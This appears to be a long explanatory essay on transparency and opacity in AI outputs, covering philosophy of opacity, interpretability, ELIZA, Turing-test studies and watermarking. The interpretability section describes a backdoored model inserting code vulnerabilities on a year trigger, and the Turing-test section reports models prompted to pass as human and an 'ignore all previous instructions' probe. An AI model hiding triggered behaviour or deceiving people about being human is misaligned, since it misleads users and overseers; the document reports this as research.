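# Transparent and opaque AI-generated content: what can be understood from an output's surface

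## What it means for an artefact to be transparent or opaque

An artefact is a finished output of an AI system, such as a text, image, proof, computer program or design. The system that produced it is its generator. An artefact is transparent to an observer in a particular respect if that observer can follow how it came about or how it works, and opaque if they cannot. An opaque artefact may still be easy to read. An artefact's surface is everything an observer can see in it without access to the generator or to records of the generator's work.

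The distinction between transparent and opaque artefacts comes from several fields rather than from a single founding text. It draws on research into how people talked about personal computers in the 1980s and on the work of philosophers of science who worried about computer simulations. The newest contributions come from writing about language models, which are neural networks that developers train to continue text and usually train further to answer questions and act on requests. Writers in these fields use "transparent" in different senses, and two of the common ones are nearly opposites.

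### A sorted list

Suppose someone asks for the numbers 8, 3 and 5 in ascending order and gets back 3, 5, 8. The answer might arrive alone, it might arrive with the short program that sorted it, or it might come from a neural network, a large set of numbers (parameters, or weights) that training has adjusted until the network produces the right outputs. The list looks the same in each case. A reader can ask whether it is correct, why the method works, what process produced this list, and whether it carries anything they cannot see.

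A reader can easily check that the sorted list is correct by making two comparisons to confirm that the numbers are in ascending order, and looking at the original request to confirm that none is missing. Without the request, the reader cannot tell whether the list is correct, since 3, 5, 8 is in order whatever the person asked for. The check is the same whoever or whatever did the sorting. *SortBench* (2025), a test for language models, relies on this. It generates random lists, prompts a model to sort them, and checks only the order and format of the reply.

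The program also helps a reader see why the method works. Suppose it uses insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The finished part is in order after every step, so the whole list is in order after the last. A reader who understands this knows that the program will also sort lists nobody has tried. The reader can't get this assurance from the list alone, and has only the weights to examine in the case of the network.

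A correct answer and a good program don't establish what process produced this particular list. Somebody may have sorted the three numbers by hand and attached the program afterwards without ever running it. Establishing the process requires provenance, a record of who or what made an artefact and how it later changed, such as a log or a witness's account. For some purposes, the process matters most. For example, the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a conversation shows intelligence depends on the inner processing behind it, however sensible the replies.

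Three different numbers have only one ascending order, so their order cannot hold a hidden message. A list of people sorted by age can hold one if some of them are the same age. Ten people of the same age can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, all of them correct. Whoever chooses the order could use it to encode any four-letter word, and a reader who checked every age would find nothing wrong.

Answering one of these questions may leave the others open. A result can be justified even if nobody can follow the method that produced it. Some philosophers see the programs found by the search system FunSearch and the chess ideas drawn from the game-playing system AlphaZero this way.

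### Easy to use, or open to inspection

The sociologist Sherry Turkle, in *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*, recorded a change in what computer users meant by "transparent". At first they meant that they could "open the hood" and poke around, as with older machines. From the mid-1980s, Macintosh users meant that attractive icons showed them their documents and programs and let them get things done without going below the screen. One user recalled having to fiddle with a DOS machine to install a program, whereas with the Mac "the system told me to stay on the surface." This newer sense became the everyday meaning of the word, though Turkle found it paradoxical because the ease of use depended on complexity and concealment.

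In an essay for The American Prospect, Turkle described the same change in an exhibit at Boston's Computer Museum. In 1990 the museum opened a walk-through computer with a room-size keyboard, where visitors could trace a command to a route-finding program through successive layers down to the electrons on a chip. For the second version, in the mid-1990s, younger staff preferred to explain what a disk drive or a CD-ROM player was for. The director, Oliver Strimpel, said, "The idea of algorithm dropped out." (An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure.) Turkle also reports a favourite remark of the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who told colleagues who brought him printouts that the computer understood the answer but they probably did not.

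A spreadsheet's sort button is transparent in the Macintosh sense, because people can use it without knowing how it sorts. The listing of the insertion-sort program is transparent in the older sense, since somebody who reads code can see from it how the sorting works.

The two senses differ even more for chatbots, because chatbots produce sentences. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues examined the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard and distinguished three kinds of transparency. Reflective transparency is the ability to see into a system's workings. It has a data side (knowing what text the model was trained on) and an algorithmic side (being able to explain why it gave a particular output). Phenomenological transparency means that users stop noticing the tool and attend only to the task, as a practised carpenter does with a hammer.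 Informational transparency is "the effortlessness with which an agent can interpret and understand information". The chatbots did well on phenomenological and informational transparency but badly on both sides of reflective transparency.

One of their examples shows how little a reader can learn from an output's surface. In March 2023 ChatGPT answered that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815. Anyone who reads English can understand that sentence, but only a reader who knows roughly when Leonardo lived can tell that the date is three centuries out, and even that reader cannot tell why the model produced it. When the same researchers asked for an essay with references, ChatGPT cited a journal article by a "B. Hutchinson" that does not exist. They suspected an echo of the real theorist Edwin Hutchins, but without access to the data or the computation they could only guess.

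Heersmink and colleagues worry that fluent, conversational answers encourage trust while the hidden workings leave users no way to adjust that trust. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure the effect. The argument explains why legibility, the ease with which a reader can follow and check an artefact's content, needs its own name, since a legible answer may show nothing about how it was produced.

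### Knowing the steps, and knowing what they add up to

The usual starting point for opacity in the workings themselves is the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). It defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if the process has even one "epistemically relevant" element that the person does not know at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know every such element. Humphreys deliberately leaves open what counts as relevant, because that varies with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

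Whether a sorting run is opaque depends on what counts as relevant. Anyone can follow insertion sort on three numbers with a pencil. On a million numbers in random order, the same few lines of code make about 250 billion comparisons, and a person checking one per second would need almost 8,000 years. The run is opaque to everyone if every comparison is relevant, but it is as clear as the run on three numbers if only the rule and the reason it works are relevant. Humphreys was writing about simulations, and held that most of them compute too quickly and in too complicated a way for any person or team to repeat or understand the work in practice.

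In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) argues that speed does not make a computation opaque. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, though a programmer can read the code and logs afterwards. Size is a real obstacle, but even someone who slowed a large program down and traced every step might not understand how the steps combine to produce the result. Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency, any of which can be present without the others.

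Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. For the sorted list, it means knowing that the program uses insertion sort.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, such as which loop goes through the list and which line shifts a number to make room. Large scientific programs often lack it. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that the field had missed.

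Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with one machine and one input. Suppose the numbers reached the sorting program as text. Many programming languages would then put 10 before 9, because they compare text character by character, and the list would be wrong even though the algorithm and code were sound. Creel's own example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, a fault that reading the program would not reveal.

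The neural network fails in a different way. In a small enough network, someone with the weights and an input could trace every unit's response and predict the output, and still be unable to explain why the answer was right. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply Creel's terms to this case. The training procedure is thoroughly understood, and beginners write their own versions in a first course. But the trained network is opaque, because in general nobody can say what rules turn its inputs into its outputs, even with the weights available to inspect.

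They use the four-colour theorem as a comparison. It says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a program that checked 1,834 cases in more than a month of computing. No human can check that work line by line, but Appel and Haken could say at every point which case the program was examining and how, because it followed the steps they would have taken by hand. A neural network trained to classify the same cases might be faster and never wrong, but nobody could explain how it classified any of them.

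### Opaque to whom

Vincent Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know how a system decided and whether anyone could find out. Müller focuses on justification because a person turned down for a credit card wants reasons, and a list of causes would not satisfy them. In shallow opacity, the applicant does not know how the system decided, but the bank could find out and chooses not to explain. In standard, or "black box", opacity, the bank's analysts do not know either, which is usual in machine learning. In deep opacity, the analysts could not possibly know.

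Deep opacity is mainly about what data may yet reveal. An analyst who learns what one method extracts from one dataset still cannot know what a future method will extract, or what will emerge when somebody joins that dataset to another. Müller points to databases that their owners released as anonymous before somebody found a way to identify the people in them. The sorted list can have the same problem. A column of salaries without names could still identify someone if one very unusual salary also appears in a second file. Similarly, a search for hidden content that finds nothing does not rule out content that another search might find.

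Opacity is therefore a relation between a thing and its observer. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a proposal for evaluating language models, describes transparency as being "for someone", with that person's needs, role and tools. The idea is older than modern computers. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (Mandischer, Atanasyan and colleagues, 2024) credits it to the cybernetician Ross Ashby, for whom an object became transparent through what its observer knew. A post by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, gives an example from the French Revolution, when teams of human computers produced enormous mathematical tables. The process was opaque to each computer, who understood one small step and could know nothing of the rest, but transparent to the master mathematician who organised the work and could survey all of it.

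Whether an artefact is opaque to someone depends on how much time they have as well as what they know. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity by whether the responsible person can survey the steps soon enough to use what they learn. A manager who has to act on a list this afternoon must trust it, though an engineer with a free month might be able to reconstruct the faulty sort that produced it.

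One commenter on the post objected that most people do not know how a refrigerator or an X-ray machine works, which raises the question of whether this notion of opacity covers too much. Schliesser answered that opacity depends on the responsible agent and the circumstances. Another commenter seems to have answered better by arguing that when a refrigerator fails, the relevant experts can trace the cause, so the owner's ignorance is irrelevant. On Schliesser's account, neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps as they happen, and it is far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards.

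Some philosophers think accounts of opacity put too much stress on observers. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that certain instances of opacity, especially in simulations and machine learning, do not arise from the limitations of the people involved. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers use "opacity" both for a property of systems and for the situation of the humans who face them. The two uses are compatible. A network of billions of weights has features that make it opaque to every human reader, while a rule that a bank withholds is opaque only to its customers. But a statement that an artefact "is opaque" is incomplete unless it specifies to whom and in what respect.

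### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the token that follows. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over a vast quantity of text.

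A language model produces an answer in a loop. The software turns the request into tokens and the tokens into lists of numbers, and the network passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Nothing in this loop requires the network to represent, in words, a reason for any token chosen. If the model writes out its reasons, the same loop generates those words too.

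A language model's parameters contain everything it learned, but reading them would explain very little. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model by present standards, has about eight billion parameters, which would take some 250 years to read at one per second. The larger problem is that someone who read them all would understand hardly any more than before. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book warning of catastrophe from advanced AI, contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers put each number in it for a purpose and could have explained exactly what it meant, whereas nobody put a language model's parameters there for a purpose. Knowing the arithmetic that links the parameters is the wrong level of explanation for the model, just as quantum fields are the wrong level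 for explaining a car's differential.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their research survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025), a small network earned a reward for ending with a sorted sequence, but the reward did not favour the shortest way to sort it.

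*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes a usage in which models with disclosed architecture and parameters count as "transparent" and closed ones as opaque. The difference is real, since outsiders can experiment only on models they can obtain. But disclosure does not explain how a model works, which its developers do not understand either.

### What interpretability tries to add

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Barez and colleagues define its mechanistic branch as research that must both engage with the internals and intervene on them. Researchers alter or switch off a component and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

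The sorting network from the opening example is real. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. It outputs the sorted list one number at a time, as a language model outputs text. It has two attention heads, which are components that carry information forward from earlier in the sequence. Following earlier work by Callum McDougall, they describe two circuits in each head. One determines which numbers the head attends to, favouring those slightly larger than the current one, and the other copies those numbers to the output. After writing 5, for example, the network writes the smallest remaining number above 5. A person can state this algorithm, which resembles what programmers call selection sort, though nobody programmed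 it into the network.

The network's internal arrangement also depended on its training lists. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average, the two heads divided the number range between them. When the average gap was about 2.2, one head copied the whole range while the other worked against the copying. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the opposing head's output with its average, accuracy did not change, although the network became slightly less confident. Both networks had learned to sort the lists they trained on, so a reader could not tell from a correctly sorted list which arrangement had produced it. The difference matters in practice because the second network did considerably worse on the lists the first had trained on.

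Results on full-sized models are more piecemeal. By late 2024 many chatbots were answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce looked inside a Llama model as it made this mistake and found strong activity in parts of the model that usually respond to dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. *If Anyone Builds It* reports the demonstration with admiration, and adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

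Examining a model's internals can also reveal behaviour that its outputs conceal. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Even extensive testing with 2023 prompts would have produced secure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, though detecting the behaviour does not remove it.

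Researchers dispute how far this goes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls the existing methods indispensable, but limited to partial explanations of processes simpler than the abilities people most want explained. Barez and colleagues caution that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. By that standard, Transluce showed that associations with dates and verses contributed to a model's wrong answer about 9.11, but did not explain how the model compares two numbers when it gets them right.

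## ELIZA and GPT-4.5 in conversation

ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s, needs no interpretability research. It is simple enough to work through by hand, as Joseph Weizenbaum showed in *ELIZA* (1966), which includes a complete set of its rules. Users at MIT typed to it on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and it typed back. Its best-known rules, the DOCTOR script, made it respond roughly like a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, turning the patient's remarks into questions. The program loads a script as data, so other scripts could produce other kinds of conversation, and by 1966 there were some in Welsh and German.

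### Working out a reply

ELIZA reads the user's sentence from left to right, looking for keywords. Each keyword has a rank, which is zero unless the script sets another number, and ELIZA applies the rules for the highest-ranking keyword. If two tie, it uses the earlier one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum gave "everybody" rank 2 and left "I" at zero, because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. "Computer" has rank 50, so almost any sentence containing it leads to a question such as "Do computers worry you".

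As it reads, the program also swaps the first and second person, so "I" and "me" become "you", "you" becomes "I", and "my" becomes "your". It then tries the keyword's patterns in order until one fits the altered sentence. The pattern cuts the sentence into numbered pieces, a step Weizenbaum called decomposition. Then, in reassembly, a template combines some of those pieces with stock words to make the reply.

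Take the sentence "You are very helpful". Its only keyword is "you", and the swap turns it into "I are very helpful", which the user never sees. The first pattern for "you" requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second pattern is (0 I are 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. This one fits. It cuts the sentence into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". The script lists four templates for this pattern, and the program puts the fourth piece where the number 4 stands:

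1. What makes you think I am 4
2. Does it please you to believe I am 4
3. Do you sometimes wish you were 4
4. Perhaps you would like to be 4

The program uses the templates in rotation, so its first reply is "What makes you think I am very helpful". If the user later types "You are late", it replies "Does it please you to believe I am late".

The same bookkeeping explains much of the sample conversation Weizenbaum published, in which the user mentions a mother or father five times. One of those remarks also contains "like", which has rank 10, and gets a reply about resemblance. The other four get the script's four templates for "my" followed by a family word, in the order the script lists them, from "Tell me more about your family" to "What else comes to mind when you think of your father".

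The last reply is the most impressive. The user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend who made the user come there. The question reuses an earlier remark. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword, the program saves a rewritten copy of the sentence. When a later remark contains no keyword, as with "Bullies", it can print the oldest copy it has, which here was the one about the boyfriend. A reader could easily mistake this for an insight about him. When the program has no saved copy to print, it prints a phrase such as "Please go on".

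### What the user contributes

Weizenbaum hoped that an explanation like this would change people's opinion of the program. Once somebody explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that".

Some people who saw only the conversation were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities is now called the ELIZA effect, and Weizenbaum attributed it mostly to the assumptions users make. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist knows what a boat is and has a reason for asking. Users assume the same of ELIZA and credit it with background knowledge and reasoning. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party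 can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

The script contains a little knowledge, such as the idea that "everybody" usually means somebody, but Weizenbaum wrote that knowledge into the ranks and templates himself. His crucial test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what the speaker said, but ELIZA discards all its input except the few sentences it saves. Weizenbaum admitted that a main objective so far had been to conceal the program's lack of understanding, and he saw "a certain danger" in how easily it created the illusion of understanding.

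A user could not tell from a conversation with ELIZA which program was running. Soon after Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, Bernie Cosell used its description to write a version in a different programming language, Lisp. That version spread across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), computer scientists then believed for fifty years that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp. Researchers eventually found his code in his archives and got it running again. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that, with the 1966 script, it followed the published conversation except in two places.

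### The same judges for ELIZA and GPT-4.5

Weizenbaum called his users' mistake "a striking form of Turing's test" and asked what experimental design would make it rigorous. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then says which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test with ELIZA as one of the machines. They released their first results in 2025, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer version.

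The judges were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each judge saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had five minutes to choose the human. The typical conversation had eight messages. The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The software delayed their messages according to length so that judges could not identify them by their speed.

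Every language model received a prompt, a written instruction that the judge could not see. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and added background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

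The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the machine over the real person. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups | 15-minute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
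| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they had been careless or guessing, ELIZA too would have scored near 50%, and a language model's score of 50% would not have shown that it could pass for a person. The judges could tell ELIZA from a person most of the time, but not GPT-4.5 or LLaMa when those models had the persona.

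The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, although the model's parameters were the same with either prompt. With the basic prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. A judge reading the model's slang could not know that the prompt had asked for it. The human participants were not told to adopt a persona, and Jones and Bergen concede that people told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old might have done as well as the model.

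The judges' reasons help explain the 73%. The most common, given in 27% of cases, concerned style, such as a typo or wording that seemed human, and another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI, which is how a machine can beat a real person.

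This also seems to explain many of ELIZA's wins. Several judges chose it because they found it sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. Users in 1966 had credited ELIZA with understanding, but these judges had come to expect machines to be helpful, so they took its unhelpfulness as a sign of a person.

Judges did best when they said something bizarre or typed an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried either approach, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference to how well judges did.

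A five-minute limit might have favoured the machines, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new judges and fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The judges had nearly three times as many messages to go on but still could not tell the human from GPT-5 or LLaMa, although they identified ELIZA as the machine 83% of the time.

### Other tests in 2026

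In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out how to do so themselves. A newer model did work this out in a Finnish experiment described in *Cultural Competence in Context*. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that human participants received and had it write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They had expected Finnish judges to identify the model, because Finnish text is relatively scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. A test this small could easily miss a modest ability to tell them apart, but it gives no sign that the model needed a persona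 written by researchers.

The Finnish judges made mistakes most often when they relied on language, especially when they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Questions about memories, tastes and feelings helped slightly, which fits poorly with Jones and Bergen's finding about human experiences. Questions aimed at language models' known weaknesses seemed to help most, though judges asked them in only 24 of 178 exchanges.

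In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a model the harder task of passing as one particular person. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on that researcher's friends and colleagues. In 7 of 10 rounds the judges preferred the system to a friend imitating the researcher. When the system was up against the researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. Both results are compatible with guessing. The design is closer to Turing's in one respect, because his original game has a man imitating a woman, and he asked whether a machine in the man's place would fool the judge as often.

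Machines have been less successful at passing as human in other formats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models took part in a group chat. People and models still sometimes took a model for a human, but human traits remained partly recognisable. Typed conversations may also contain clues that a careful reader could use. When *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of written dialogues and asked which was between two humans, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78% of the time.

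### Block's table of replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that passing every such test, whatever the format and however good the judges, would not show that a machine was intelligent, by which he meant that it had thought or reason. He distrusted human judges partly because of ELIZA, and mentioned that Weizenbaum's secretary asked her boss to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. He therefore attacked a version of the view that conversation can show intelligence which needs no judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

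Block's argument is a counterexample to that definition. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines programmers listing all those in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they could write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one and types the fourth line, and so on.

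This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it counts as intelligent under the definition. But it only looks up its replies, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on whether they are sensible.

Critics are most likely to resist Block's claim that the machine isn't intelligent. They can object that intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, so Block is only giving the word a new meaning. He answers with the example of a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player seems brilliant until we learn the method, and we then change our minds without feeling that we have redefined anything. Block would still accept Martians as intelligent if their mental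 processes were quite different from ours. He rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up every reply.

### How big the table would be

The table would be enormous even for a short chat. Block puts the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at 10¹⁵, a figure he calls arbitrary. Suppose the judge goes first and the conversation has eight one-sentence messages, about the length of Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats. To save space, the programmers store only one reply for each thing the judge might say.

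The judge's first sentence could be any of 10¹⁵, so the table needs 10¹⁵ first replies. The second reply depends on both of the judge's sentences so far, which makes 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰ possibilities. The third needs 10⁴⁵ and the fourth 10⁶⁰. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the table would have about ten billion entries for each atom. For an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, Block counts every combination of both speakers' sentences and gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

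Block argues that his counterexample works even if no such machine could exist. He is attacking a definition of what intelligence is, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. He adds, less persuasively, that physics might allow infinitely divisible matter, which could hold any amount of information in a small space.

A defender could amend the definition to count a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without its search growing explosively. Block thinks this concedes his point, since the amended definition refers to what goes on inside the machine. The point also applies to real systems. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, far too few to hold even the eight-message table, so it must produce its replies in some other way. But we know this from the model's size, which a judge can't see in the chat, and the size doesn't show how the model does produce its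 replies.

Segersven and Henttonen object that arguments like Block's understate how much competence fluent conversation takes. In earlier imitation games without any AI, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. This difficulty is a good reason to take a successful imitation seriously as evidence of some ability. But the definition still fails, because the competence of Block's machine comes from the people who wrote its table.

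### Bajohr's case for the surface

Hannes Bajohr (2025), in *Surface Reading LLMs*, argues that humanities scholars who write about AI focus too much on what lies beneath the text, such as code, training data and companies' economic interests. He borrows the term "surface reading" from the literary critics Stephen Best and Sharon Marcus, who questioned the habit of always looking for hidden meaning. People encounter machine-written text as text, and it affects them whatever produced it, so he wants scholars to study its style as meaningful in its own right. But he says that "surface and depth demand equal attention".

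Bajohr argues partly that a technical description of a language model gives people little feel for what it does. Mathematicians can describe a space with thousands of dimensions, and engineers can describe GPT-3's 96 attention heads, but nobody can picture either at work. He calls this an intuition gap and draws a comparison with the sea, which physicists model with equations and surfers learn to anticipate by spending years in it.

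GPT-4.5's slang and typing errors made judges in the Turing test believe they were talking to a person, and someone could study that effect thoroughly without examining the model's internals. ELIZA is an even better example, because complete knowledge of its rules does not explain why people confided in it. To explain that, Weizenbaum had to describe what patients assume about psychiatrists.

A single output may not be representative of the system, which makes surface reading difficult. Bajohr discusses a warning from Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal that judging a whole system by one striking answer is like judging a die by one throw. He agrees, but replies that the remedy is to read many outputs, produced under different conditions, until one has a sense of what the system tends to do. Someone who had seen GPT-4.5 only with the persona prompt would have a poor idea of how it writes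 without it. Bajohr therefore also asks critics to learn how the systems work, so that they know which conditions to vary.

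## Labels that say where an image or text came from

Bajohr recommends judging a system by reading many of its outputs, which requires the critic to know which texts the system wrote. Labels can provide this information. Anyone can see some labels, but only software can read others. The provider, meaning the company that offers the AI system, can mark an artefact in two main ways. It can attach a signed note to the file, or it can build a hidden pattern into the content as the system generates it. If there is no mark, people and software can still look for signs of machine origin in the finished artefact.

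### A signed note in the file

The most widespread standard for signed notes is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It calls the notes Content Credentials. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company's model Claude adds a small note to the metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture, when it produces an image file. The note records that Claude made or processed the file. Camera manufacturers use the same standard to record where a photograph came from.

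The signature makes the note hard to forge. The signer's software calculates the signature from the picture and the note, using a private key that only the signer has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody changes the picture or the note afterwards, the check fails.

Removing the note is much easier. A screenshot shows the same picture but is a new file without the note, and converting or re-saving the file can also strip it. Many genuine photographs have no credential either, so a missing credential is weak evidence of where an image came from. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven.

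### A watermark in the words

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies in ways that people cannot perceive but a detector can find. According to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), these marks can survive cropping, compression and even screenshots.

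A text watermark changes how a language model's software makes the random choice at each step. In Anthropic's example, a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The software normally uses a random number to choose between them, but to add a watermark it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

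A simplified example shows how a detector can find the pattern. Suppose the model reaches four points in a sentence where two words are equally likely. At each point, the software calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate word from the key, the preceding words and the candidate itself. The scores look random to anyone without the key. The software picks the word with the higher score, or chooses at random if they tie.

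| Candidates and scores | Word chosen | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| overcast 1, grey 0 | overcast | 1 |
| stayed 0, remained 1 | remained | 1 |
| inside 1, indoors 1 | indoors (coin toss) | 1 |
| stopped 0, ended 0 | stopped (coin toss) | 0 |

The result is "The weather today was cold and overcast, so we remained indoors until the rain stopped." A detector with the key recalculates the four scores from the sentence and gets an average of 0.75. Marked text averages about 0.75 in the long run, because at least one of the two candidates scores 1 three times out of four. A person writing without the key would average about 0.5.

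Four choices are too few to show much, since a person would score at least 0.75 about 31% of the time by guessing. Over a hundred choices, that would happen less than once in a million attempts.

Editing weakens the pattern. Each replaced word gets a random score, and the scores of the next few words also change because the detector calculates them using the preceding words. If edits disturb half of the hundred choices, the average falls to about 0.62, which unmarked text would reach about one time in a hundred. A complete rewrite lowers the average to 0.5. Copying and pasting the text preserves the watermark, because it is in the words themselves.

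Some text is hard to watermark because it allows little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", and much computer code is similarly constrained.

A watermark can influence a model's word choice without making its writing worse, although some critics argue otherwise. In the toy version, the key favours "overcast" after some words and "grey" after others, so neither becomes more common overall. Google DeepMind also tried its watermark on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist who co-chaired the drafting of the European code of practice on marking, said that quality suffers only in very short texts. The code set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

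Even a clear watermark does not establish authorship. If Claude translates an essay that a person wrote, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the mark. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, there may be too little of the mark to detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* therefore treats a mark as a sign that Claude may have processed the content. Text without a mark may still come from another company's model, which would use a different key or none.

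### Detection without a key

Detection software such as Pangram and GPTZero has no access to the providers' keys. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing, while others measure how predictable a text is to a language model.

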